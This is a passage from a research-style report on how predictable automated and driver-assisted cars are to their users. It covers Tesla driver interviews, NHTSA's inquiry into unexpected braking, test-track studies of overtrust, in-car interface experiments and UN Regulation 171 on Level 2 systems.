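| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Lane keeping | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No driver described feeling unsafe when the car had followed their reasons. But drivers still felt safe in 13 of the 50 cases where it had not, including a quarter of those about braking and four of the nine about lane changes.

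Some drivers felt safe because they could easily intervene. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car slowed too late for a stop sign, but had "never felt unsafe". Others believed the car drove better than they did. One had often seen it move into a lane that did not look faster but soon turned out to be, and no longer thought this was a coincidence.

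A driver can disagree with an action and still predict it. The driver with a foot on the accelerator knew the car might brake suddenly, though not when, and was ready for it. Drivers felt less secure when they had no such expectation. One did not fully trust the system because "it can just do something wrong very fast", such as braking hard for a pedestrian at a crossing.

The table counts passages rather than people. The search words for perceived safety included "happy" and "comfort". The researchers also judged the driver's feelings and the car's behaviour from the same remarks. A driver who complained of feeling unsafe may have made the car's behaviour sound more at odds with their wishes, which would strengthen the apparent link between the driver's feelings and the car's behaviour.

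### Why drivers switched the system off

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) used the same interviews with 103 people to study why drivers turned off Autopilot and FSD Beta. Many did so before the car had made any mistake. One driver described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate hard enough, and said, "Sometimes I'm just not willing to find out."

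Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done. Intervening early can be the safest choice, but the driver then does not learn whether the car could have handled the situation, and may have the same doubt at the next left turn.

Drivers also found predicting the car tiring. One switched FSD Beta off at the end of the day to avoid the "stress of figuring out" whether it would slow down in the middle of an intersection. Another kept it "on a very short leash" where they had not tested it enough. Some tried each software update on the same stretches of road before deciding whether to keep using it.

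Drivers also took over for reasons that had little to do with danger. Those in a hurry did so because the car was slower and more cautious than they were, which is a complaint about its effectiveness. Some enjoyed driving. Others were embarrassed, including one who wanted a bumper sticker explaining that a student was driving, because the car had signalled for a lane change it did not need after another driver had made room.

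How often people switch a system off is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe they feel. The interviews also do not show how common each reason for switching off was. The researchers listed a reason if at least five people mentioned it. They recruited participants from online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent of those they interviewed were men. The software was an early version.

### The inquiry into unexpected braking

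Several drivers complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. One said the car slowed from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly on an Interstate in perfect weather, and that a car behind nearly hit it. The driver did not use the system for about a month afterwards.

The US regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into such braking on 16 February 2022, covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency asked Tesla for information that May and for an update two years later (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024). It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026) and announced the closure on 2 July.

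NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, or about one for every 588 cars. Including reports from Tesla and other sources, it counted 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars. Its table lists no crashes, fires or injuries.

The agency gave several reasons for closing the inquiry, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not brought them close enough to the vehicle behind to lead to a collision. Tesla had also released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. There were 300 incident reports when the inquiry opened, but 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time it closed.

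A simple calculation shows why the distance to the vehicle behind matters. If the driver behind brakes in the same way as the car in front but starts later, then

distance lost = drop in speed × delay

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drop of 10 mph by the car ahead shrinks the gap by about 7 metres, and a drop from 80 to 40 mph shrinks it by 27 metres. In the second case, a driver following two seconds behind at 80 mph starts with a gap of 72 metres and still has 45 left. A driver 0.7 seconds behind starts with 25 metres and hits the car. The same unexpected action can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how closely the next vehicle is following.

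The absence of crashes among so many incidents is good evidence that this braking seldom caused serious harm. It does not rule out such harm, because a driver who ran into the back of a Tesla might not have known that the car had braked without cause, or thought to tell NHTSA. The fall in complaints may be due to better software, but it may also be because some owners got used to the braking, stopped using the system or gave up complaining.

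NHTSA's finding is about the hazard from the braking, not whether drivers could foresee it or were wrong to dislike it. Unpredictable braking that rarely causes a crash can still frighten people and lead them to stop using a system.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 involved Teslas that had stopped completely in freeway lanes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes them based on reporting by the news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla said it had verified that a driver assistance system was engaged.

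One car stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. The other stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October. A Ford pickup hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.

The public does not know why either car stopped. Each may have stopped because it detected an obstacle that was not there, because its driver did not respond to warnings, or because something broke. Tesla redacted its account of each crash, the software version, and whether the system was operating where it was designed to, calling these details confidential business information. Without them, nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the automation caused the stops or whether the drivers could have foreseen them.

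The crashes do not directly contradict NHTSA's finding about unexpected braking. Both cars were 2020 models, so they were outside the inquiry, which concerned sudden deceleration anyway. A car stopped in its lane endangers every vehicle that approaches, whereas one that slows briefly mainly endangers the vehicle right behind it for a few seconds. At 70 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g needs about 118 metres to stop, and at night may not realise in time that the car ahead is stationary.

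Two crashes are too few to establish how often such stops happen, but they show that NHTSA's finding should not be extended to every kind of unexpected stop. The danger of an unpredictable action depends on what the car does, how long the action lasts and who is nearby.

### When drivers expect the car to cope

A car can also be dangerous because its driver has learned to expect good performance. Trent Victor and colleagues studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

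Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented the crashes.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the object. The drivers saw it but did not understand that they needed to act. Ordinary inattention cannot explain this, and a camera that checked only where drivers were looking would have found nothing wrong.

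With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers will not let them hit anything, which could make them slower to intervene than on a public road. Even so, the result shows that a person can watch the road, know in general that the car has limits, and still fail to recognise one when it matters.

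### Foreseeing the car's limits

For half an hour, the drivers in that experiment could probably have predicted almost everything their car did. Suppose a car copes with 999 out of every 1,000 obstacles and fails only when the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a stationary one. A supervisor who always gives the car a 0.999 probability of coping has an average surprisal of 0.011 bits per obstacle. Another supervisor knows when the car fails and, in that situation, gives a 0.9 probability of failure. This supervisor's average is close to zero, about a hundredth of a bit lower. A questionnaire on predictability would be unlikely to detect the difference, but only the second supervisor is ready to brake when the car fails.

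Knowing how a car usually acts also protects a supervisor, for example when the car is late to brake for a queue, but only if the car behaves in a recognisably consistent way in that situation. This knowledge was little help to the test-track drivers because they had not seen how the car responded to an object that suddenly came into view.

Supervisors therefore need to foresee a car's limits as well as its usual actions, early enough to intervene. Drivers have to recognise when the car may not handle the particular situation in front of them. The crashes on the test track show that a general warning that the system is imperfect is not enough.

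Some limits are hard for a driver to judge without help from the car. A driver can see fog, but not how much it has degraded the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns this problem in an estimated 2.4 million Teslas. From October 2024 to March 2026, the agency's preliminary evaluation examined whether the software failed to detect when poor visibility had impaired it and to warn the driver appropriately.

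## Ways to make a capable car's actions easier to foresee

### Acting earlier

The simplest way to give users more notice is to start the car's actions earlier. Passengers can feel the motion without looking at a screen, and people outside can see it. At AstaZero, the defensive car's early braking made it clearer what it would do, while the aggressive car's full stop at the zebra crossing showed unambiguously that it was giving way.

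For *Comfort in automated driving*, Bellem, Thiel and colleagues (2018) had 72 people in a simulator rate three versions each of a lane change, an acceleration and a deceleration. The versions differed in how strong the acceleration was and how it built up and faded. For lane changes, the team recommends small accelerations and early motion feedback, so that passengers soon feel the car start to move sideways. Bellem's dissertation, *Comfort in Automated Driving*, also reports that participants preferred lane changes with an early onset.

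Participants found braking least comfortable when it copied a human driver's, although people who are new to automated cars expect the cars to drive as they themselves do. Familiar motion is therefore not always the most comfortable. But participants rated comfort and did not have to predict any manoeuvres, so the experiment only indirectly supports early action as a way to make a car predictable.

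A car that brakes early can lose little time. Suppose two cars approach a red light at 80 km/h. One brakes at 0.10 g from 252 metres before the line, and the other brakes at 0.32 g from 79 metres before it. When the light turns green, both accelerate at 0.15 g. The table compares them once both are back at 80 km/h.

| Time from the first car's braking to the green light | Position of the early-braking car |
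|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.9 s behind |
| 9.3 s | 2.7 s behind |
| 14.9 s | 3.0 s ahead |
| 23 s or more | Level |

The early-braking car never loses more than 2.7 seconds. It can also gain time, because it may still be rolling when the light changes, while the other car has to start from a stop. The calculation leaves out the drivers behind, who may resent slowing down so far from the light.

Stopping completely for a pedestrian delays a car more than slowing down does. If a car travelling at 30 km/h brakes at 0.13 g and accelerates again at 0.09 g, a full stop delays it by 8.0 seconds, plus any time it stands still, while slowing to 10 km/h delays it by 3.5 seconds.

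Pedestrians who know that a car always yields also have less reason to wait for it. In an invented example, a car takes four minutes to drive down a street, and each stop for a pedestrian adds 8 seconds. Two stops add only 16 seconds, but if ten people cross because they are certain the car will stop, the trip takes 80 seconds, or a third, longer. There is little evidence that people take advantage of predictable cars in this way. In the motorway merging experiment, some drivers sped up to get ahead of the automated car, but they may have done so because they found it hard to predict.

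A car can be predictable without always giving way if it shows early that it plans to go, by holding a steady speed and position. This only partly solves the problem, because the car must still brake if someone steps out, and a pedestrian who knows this can take advantage of it.

A car also needs early information to act early, so it cannot slow in advance for a child who runs out from behind a van. The earlier it acts, the less information it has about what other people will do. If it slows for a pedestrian who then continues along the pavement, its passengers feel it brake for no reason. Making a car act earlier may therefore replace some late surprises with false alarms.

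### Messages about what the car detects and plans

Messages can give users information that the car's motion cannot, such as which vehicle it is braking for. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, tested such messages in a simulator experiment funded partly by SHAPE-IT. Twenty-two people supervised a Level 2 car on a motorway at 100 km/h. When another vehicle merged in front of it, the car either braked or changed lane. Each person drove once without an interface and once with each of these four:

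- a bird's-eye view of nearby traffic, with a written message when the car detected a merging vehicle
- the same view and message, plus a written message about what the car was about to do
- the first interface, plus a voice that said "merging vehicle detected"
- all of the above, plus a spoken announcement such as "we are slowing down".

The messages appeared four seconds before the other vehicle began to merge. In a pilot survey, 15 of 24 people trusted the car more with this timing than with messages at the moment of merging, and only one trusted it less.

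Trust was highest with the full interface, and significantly higher than with either interface that described only the surroundings. Announcing the manoeuvre in writing alone did not significantly increase trust. The table compares the effect of the interface with that of the traffic situation, using partial eta squared (larger means a stronger effect).

| What varied | Effect on trust | Effect on perceived risk |
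|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.20 | 0.11 (p = 0.050) |
| Distance at which the other vehicle merged | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| How the car responded | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The car's behaviour mattered far more than the information the interface gave about it, partly because the team chose very different situations, with merging gaps of 5 and 25 metres and braking of about 0.2 and 0.8 g. The interfaces made almost no difference to how many people pressed the brake. Participants braked only when a vehicle merged 5 metres ahead and the car braked at 0.8 g. In that situation, eight braked with every interface and eight never braked.

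The car gave the same spoken announcement, "we are slowing down," before both gentle and very hard braking, so drivers knew it would slow down but not how sharply. A designer could use different wording for the two if the car knows four seconds ahead how hard it will have to brake.

### A three-day study of driving videos

Repeated exposure might teach people how a car behaves. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people in the United States watch driving videos recorded in Ulm, Germany. Each person watched an eight-minute video every morning and evening for three days.

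Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs that image-recognition software had detected. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted they would cross. The researchers left in the software's mistakes so that viewers could see its limits. The table shows how average ratings changed. The last column divides each change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings differ.

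| Rating | First day | Third day | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.39 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 0.30 |

All three changes were significant, but the study had no group without the overlays, so the changes may have come from people getting used to the car after several uneventful rides.

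The predictability score came from Körber's questionnaire, which also includes items on whether people understood why things happened. Participants answered a separate question about whether it was always clear what the car would do next, and their answers did not change significantly from day to day. They may have come to understand the car better without getting better at foreseeing its actions. The overlays showed what the software had detected and what it predicted pedestrians would do, but not the car's planned path. A few participants asked for that information, including signals for turning and braking.

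Trust rose even though people could see the software's mistakes. One participant noticed that it had labelled a statue as a person. Of the 25 people who left comments, ten complained about incorrect overlays and nine about clutter or flicker, which gave one of them headaches.

### Saying what the car will do and saying why

"We are slowing down" describes an action, while "merging vehicle detected" gives a reason for it. Experiments comparing the two kinds of message have had mixed results:

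- Koo and colleagues (2015) used spoken messages. Giving the reason increased trust, but announcing the action had no significant effect, as Kim and colleagues summarize it.
- Ma and colleagues (2021) used visual displays. Showing the surroundings and the planned manoeuvre increased trust more than showing the surroundings alone, according to the same summary.
- Ha and colleagues (2020) found that explanations linking an action to its cause produced the most trust in low-risk situations, but that people preferred no explanation in high-risk ones, according to Jansen and colleagues.
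- Omeiza and colleagues (2021) found that explaining causes helped people with tasks such as predicting the car's actions, but did not directly increase trust, Jansen and colleagues report.

The last result is the most relevant to predictability because it concerns people's actual predictions. It also shows that a designer who judged explanations only by trust could reject one that helps people predict what the car will do.

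Whether a driver needs to be told the action or the reason probably depends on what they can already see. In the merging experiment, drivers could see the other vehicle, so they knew the reason. But they couldn't be sure what the car would do, because it braked in half of the encounters and changed lane in the other half. Announcing "we are slowing down" removed that uncertainty, which may be why it helped. If a car brakes for something its driver has not noticed, announcing "obstacle ahead" lets the driver know where to look and makes braking an obvious response.

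Explaining the reason for an action can also help the driver foresee what the car will do later. In a scenario from *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), an automated car slows to 20 km/h on an apparently empty street, and a school then comes into view from behind trees. An announcement that the car is slowing prepares the driver for the slowdown. If the driver is also told that the school is the reason, they can guess that the car will stay slow until it has passed the school and will slow down again at the next one.

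Users may understand the car's reason for an action and still disagree with it. In an online study of this scenario and one other, one of the 206 participants took control and complained that 20 km/h was too slow. In an earlier workshop, some participants wanted a minimal display that alerted them only in emergencies, while others wanted to see everything the car was processing and planning.

### When messages distract or mislead

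The full interface in the merging experiment gave two spoken messages at each of eight encounters in about ten minutes. At that rate, a half-hour commute would include about 48 messages. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent messages may annoy drivers, and their two-hour experiment was too short to show how people would feel after a month.

Visual messages are quieter but take drivers' eyes off the road. All four interfaces made participants look at the display more, and three significantly reduced the time they spent looking at the road. Nine of the 22 participants preferred sound alone for announcements of the car's actions, ten preferred sound and text, and three preferred text alone.

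A car could announce only the actions its user is unlikely to expect. It might say nothing when it stops behind a visible queue but give a reason when it brakes on an apparently clear road. To do this well, it would need to estimate what the user has seen, which is difficult because some passengers watch the road for most of a trip and others hardly look up.

A convincing display can also lead people to trust a car more than it deserves. Suppose a Level 2 car meets 1,000 obstacles and fails to brake for ten of them. Its display highlights the 990 it brakes for and eight of the other ten, which the car detects but misjudges how to handle. The car is certain to fail when an obstacle has no highlight, but a highlight lowers the chance of failure only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A driver who takes a highlight as proof that the car will brake will be wrong in eight of the ten dangerous cases.

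The test-track drivers who crashed while looking at an obstacle had assumed, without any display, that the car would respond to it. Highlighting the obstacle on a display could strengthen that assumption. Showing the planned action, such as the point where the car intends to stop, would be more useful because the driver could notice when no stop was planned.

Some designers have tried to prevent overtrust by showing how uncertain the car is. Jansen and colleagues cite one study in which a symbol signalling the system's limits improved trust and awareness of the situation, and two in which bars or percentages reduced trust. Less trust may be appropriate, though, when the car is performing poorly.

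Explanations may also help less when something has gone wrong. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports four experiments with first-time passengers. In the first three, feedback about what the car perceived and intended improved their experience. In the fourth, such feedback had limits when the car failed in a way that was not dangerous, perhaps because passengers who understand a problem may still want someone to solve it.

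Most of these studies used simulators or videos, but Basantis (2019), in *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle “Intentions”*, put passengers in the back of a car that drove itself on a closed road in Virginia. They heard sounds, saw a display of the planned path, or both. According to Kim and colleagues, a later paper by Basantis and others reported that people trusted the car more and felt safer with spoken or other audible notice of manoeuvres than with visual information alone.

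The car followed planned routes, and the sounds played when it entered zones the researchers had marked on a map. In ordinary traffic, a car may not decide what to do until a second before it acts, so it cannot signal its action any earlier. A designer could make it commit earlier, but it would then be slower to use a gap that opened unexpectedly.

### Choosing a driving style

In many cars, drivers can already adjust settings such as the maximum speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Some manufacturers combine several settings in one profile. In late 2025, Tesla's profiles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" and affected the car's speed and how readily it changed lanes.

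A profile can narrow the range of actions a user has to expect. Across the two AstaZero styles, braking for the red light could begin from 252 to 79 metres before the line, a range of 173 metres. A user who knows the car is in its defensive style can expect braking to begin between 252 and 194 metres before the line, a range of 58 metres. For the aggressive style, the range is 69 metres.

Knowing how the current driving profile behaves makes the car's actions easier to foresee, and a passenger could learn this without having chosen the profile. Someone who selects "sporty" for the first time does not yet know where the car will brake. Individual settings are easier to understand. For example, changing the following gap from one second to two at 100 km/h increases the distance from 28 to 56 metres, and the driver can see the result at once.

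The studies of driving style described earlier assigned styles to participants, so they cannot show whether choosing a profile makes a car's actions easier to foresee. They do suggest that the profile itself affects predictability. In the rural-road simulator, for instance, people found the passive style more predictable than the sporty one. A driver who chooses a faster profile may therefore make better progress but find the car less predictable.

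Manufacturers may also need fewer driving profiles than they suppose. Bellem and colleagues found that personality traits did not affect which manoeuvres people preferred, and that self-reported driving style had only a marginal effect. They concluded that one style could be recommended for people with different personalities. However, they measured comfort, and a person in a hurry may want the car to drive faster even if the ride is less comfortable.

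A car that adapts its driving style to its user also becomes harder to predict, a problem that fixed profiles avoid. Suppose the car learns from the driver's interventions and, over a month, moves the point where it starts to brake from 200 to 150 metres before a light. The new behaviour may suit the driver better, but the driver's past experience is now misleading, as it can be after a software update, and there are no release notes to explain the change.

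### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulators can require manufacturers to give notice whether or not customers ask for it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems. Many countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle regulations, but the United States does not belong to the agreement behind them.

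The original text took effect on 22 September 2024. It requires a car to inform its driver about the system's status, any manoeuvre under way, detected failures and limits that it is approaching. What the driver must receive before a manoeuvre depends on who starts it:

| How the manoeuvre starts | What the original text requires |
|---|---|
| The driver commands it | An explicit command, without a prior request from the system |
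| The system proposes it and the driver confirms | A visual signal and enough time to confirm |
| The system starts it | Visual information, where possible at least three seconds ahead |

Asking the driver to confirm a manoeuvre makes it very easy to foresee, since a driver who has just approved a lane change will expect it. But drivers have to answer each request, and a gap in traffic may close before they do.

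Giving three seconds' notice before a lane change has a similar drawback. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another approaches from behind in the next lane at 130 km/h, the distance between them shrinks by 25 metres in that time. A gap that was large enough when the notice appeared may be too small by the time the car changes lanes.

The regulation requires a manoeuvre to be "predictable and manageable for other road users". For a lane change, the car must normally signal for at least three seconds before it begins to cross the lane marking. The regulation also protects effectiveness by requiring the system to complete the manoeuvre "without undue delay".

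However, the regulation defines a manoeuvre as a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so braking in a lane does not count. The rules on notice before a manoeuvre do not require a car to announce that it will brake for a red light, or to warn its driver before the kind of unexpected braking that Tesla owners reported. Speed changes must remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, but a driver can manage a sudden slowdown without having foreseen it.

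Another weakness of visual notice is that a driver reading a message on the dashboard counts as looking away from the driving task. The regulation requires the car to monitor where the driver is looking, and it does not count the dashboard as an area relevant to driving.

UNECE acknowledges that drivers may supervise a system less as it gets better, and that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered. Its regulation requires manufacturers to provide free, understandable information about what the system can do, but drivers may not read it.

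### How the rules stood in late 2026

UNECE has since expanded what Level 2 cars may do. The first major set of changes, the 01 series of amendments, introduced rules for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Countries also voted 41 to 0 to remove references to such manoeuvres from the original version to prevent misinterpretation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The original three-second clause concerned these manoeuvres, so it should not be read as the current rule for every Level 2 car.

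Countries adopted a 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that the new rules allow a car to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere, including in cities. The council calls the technology risky.

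Amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months of notification, according to the European Commission (2025). The 02 series was therefore probably not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a separate proposal, due for a vote in November, that would let cars using the 01 series omit some reminders to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

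Norway's representative objected during the January negotiations that the new permissions could make Level 2 systems too similar to fully automated ones. China's representative asked whether, before the rules were changed again, anyone had evidence that the earlier ones were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments added new uses rather than correcting safety defects in the previous one.

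That reply does not cover how well drivers can foresee the new manoeuvres. A driver who no longer has to confirm overtaking may arrive sooner, but has to rely on advance notice from the car, or on knowing how it usually drives, to tell when it is about to pull out.
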